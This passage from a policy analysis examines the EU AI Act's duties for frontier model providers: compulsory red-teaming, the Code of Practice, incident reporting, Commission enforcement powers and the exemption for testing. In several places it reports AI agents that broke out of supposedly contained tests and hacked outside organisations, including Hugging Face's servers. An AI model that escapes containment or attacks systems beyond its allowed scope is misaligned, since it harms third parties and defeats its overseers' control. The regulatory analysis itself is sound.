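Systemic risk means a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be subject to the heaviest duties in Europe and none under SB 53. The Act also has no equivalent of California's $500 million revenue test.

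The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of these models:

1. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing".
2. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that stem from developing the model.
3. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".
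4. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first duty makes red-teaming compulsory, so a provider in Europe can't avoid bad results by not testing. Neither SB 53 nor President Biden's executive order made red-teaming compulsory.

Article 55 doesn't specify who should do the testing, how long it should take, or what result should stop a release. Those details come from a voluntary document. A company might claim that one automated overnight run was enough, though the article's words "state of the art" make that hard to defend.

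### How the Code of Practice fits in

Thirteen independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help providers meet Article 53. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security, which helps providers of models with systemic risk meet Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

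Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under Articles 53 and 55. NIST's draft has no such role because the United States has no equivalent federal duty.

However, Samwald and colleagues state that a signatory's adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Act offers stronger protection to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These companies are legally presumed to comply. Until such a standard exists, the Code is the main guide.

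### Testing and outside evaluators under the Code

A signatory must adopt a safety framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before launch. A company that notified the Commission on 1 March and planned to launch on 1 June would have until 29 March to adopt its framework. The signatory must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

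During development, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for instance each time training has used a set amount of computing power. Before launch, they must complete a full assessment in which they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories add safeguards and assess the model again. Every signatory has to consider the four systemic risks that the Commission named when enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

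As in California, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But under the Code it must justify them in a document that a regulator reads in full, so a company that accepted very high risks would at least have to explain why.

Several of the Code's testing measures resemble NIST's advice but use "will" instead of "should". *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the Code's requirement that evaluators draw out a model's full ability and match the skills of likely attackers, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. Under the Code, signatories must also test whether an attacker could get around any safeguard on which their decision to release a model depends.

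The largest difference is in the use of outside evaluators. NIST's 2025 draft treats independence as one factor to consider in choosing a red team, while the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. The first applies if the company has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, and the second applies if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and a busy company may not look very hard.

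Signatories must also give these evaluators enough access, which can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness in the model only because OpenAI had supplied a version without the usual filters. Under the Code, signatories would be expected to provide that kind of access, which would no longer be left to their discretion.

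### Incident reports under the Code

Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report a serious incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover what happened, whom it harmed, how the model was involved and what caused it.

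The Code also calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt. California officials decided that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, partly because it caused no known injuries. The incident would fit the Code's category much better, assuming the AI Act applied to the models.

Companies may hesitate to report an incident if they think the report will count against them. Samwald and colleagues therefore state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, but the Commission can still start asking questions based on a report.

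Signatories send these reports to the authorities. Under the Code, they are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves them considerable room to publish little.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It does not list DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

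Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta later signed the White House accord of September 2026, which has no stated penalty. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but did not sign the accord.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, for example, could use its own methods of adversarial testing but would have to persuade the AI Office that they were state of the art. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has said non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*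 (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that observers in August 2025 expected this to mean smaller fines for signatories.

Bertuzzi adds that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since a company that declines can expect more paperwork and perhaps a larger fine. An American court might ask whether officials were treating such a document as binding, as one did with the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance in *Appalachian Power*. But the European legislature wrote the underlying duties itself and let companies meet them without signing. Meta, which refused to sign, faces no penalty for refusing if it can prove that its tests are good enough.

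The Commission has also issued guidelines on which models and companies the Act covers. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that ignored them would probably have to go to court to prove it was right.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

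The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It must explain the request |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents must be insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
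| Request measures (Article 93) | Ask a provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore owe up to 30% of it.

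The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that the maximum fine for withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is the same as for other breaches, so a company can't expect to save money by hiding a breach. The Act sets no lower ceiling on these fines for providers of general-purpose models, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to a model's source code. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

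The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of an infringement. In less urgent cases, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A provider can also offer to fix a problem, and under *Article 93* the European Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter. American officials did something similar when they lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models in return for promises.

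Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to red-team. If a company skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission could fine it but could not use that clause to make it run the tests. The Commission could ask for safeguards only after its own evaluation had raised a serious concern about systemic risk. It could also ask the company to withdraw the model, though that seems a drastic response to skipped tests.

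### How the Commission has used its powers

Two days before its powers began, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September, it had sent its first requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright to companies it did not name (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

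In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an inquiry into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

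After receiving the first set of documents, the AI Office could ask again, and a misleading answer could bring a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. An agency without legal powers could only have accepted the documents or asked again without the threat of a fine.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not seem to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model so far.

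### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The Act exempts the research, testing and development that a company does before placing a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. These exceptions make sense because a university or start-up would struggle to experiment if every prototype needed full documentation. But testing can also cause harm, as it did when the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations during tests.

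The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, as happened with Hugging Face's servers. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Nobody at OpenAI intended the models to attack Hugging Face, so the companies can argue that the attack does not meet this definition.

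The Commission's better argument may be that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from its use. That requirement would achieve little if nothing a company did during development could count. Samwald and colleagues likewise expect signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before launch. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

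This argument is strongest if the company later sold the model in Europe or had already released an earlier version of it. If the company never released the model, it is hard to see how it became a provider of that model. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. If it ruled for the companies, lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover dangerous tests, which some critics already want.

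### What the Commission can check, and how soon

The AI Office needs people who can tell a thorough red-team exercise from a superficial one. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The European Commission can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which it appointed in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Before it appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for the companies that make them.

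Enforcement is also slow. The Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission could now compel access, but it would still have to follow its procedures.

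Enforcement of the EU's law on large online platforms gives a rough idea of how long a fine could take. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in December 2025. At that speed, a fine for the hacks of summer 2026 would come around the end of 2028, when nobody would be using the models concerned. The US Commerce Department took three days to restrict Anthropic's models, though it gave no specific reasons.

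The threat of US tariffs may slow the Commission further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. A commissioner deciding whether to fine OpenAI would have to consider how new tariffs might affect European exporters, as well as the evidence.

### Vague duties and models outside the market

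The Act's most important terms are vague. Cybersecurity must be "adequate", and testing must reflect "the state of the art". In the hypothetical hospital case, the red team made 400 attempts against the improved safeguards and none succeeded. The company could call this testing state of the art, while a regulator might want several thousand attempts. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, a company could also argue that it had reasonably misunderstood the duty.

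The Act's duties also depend on whether a model is on the European market. They don't arise for a model that a developer releases everywhere except Europe, though a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. According to one of the Act's recitals, a model that a company uses purely internally, such as for its own research, doesn't count as being on the market if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Act doesn't apply to military systems either, as a member of the European Parliament complained in a debate on Mythos, according to Agence Europe.

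Binding rules therefore give the European Union real power over models that companies sell there, but much less over models they are still testing or have decided not to sell.

### Japan and South Korea

A statute can also impose duties with weak penalties or none. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no fines. Article 7 requires companies that provide products or services using AI to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offers guidance and advice. A company that declined to cooperate would risk its reputation and its relations with officials, much as it would if it ignored NIST's guidance.

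South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks much more like the European law. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their most powerful systems, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations.

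The maximum fine, however, is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that saved $600,000 by neglecting these duties would save about 30 times that amount. The ministry could fine a company for breaking Article 32 only if the company ignored an order to correct the problem, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.
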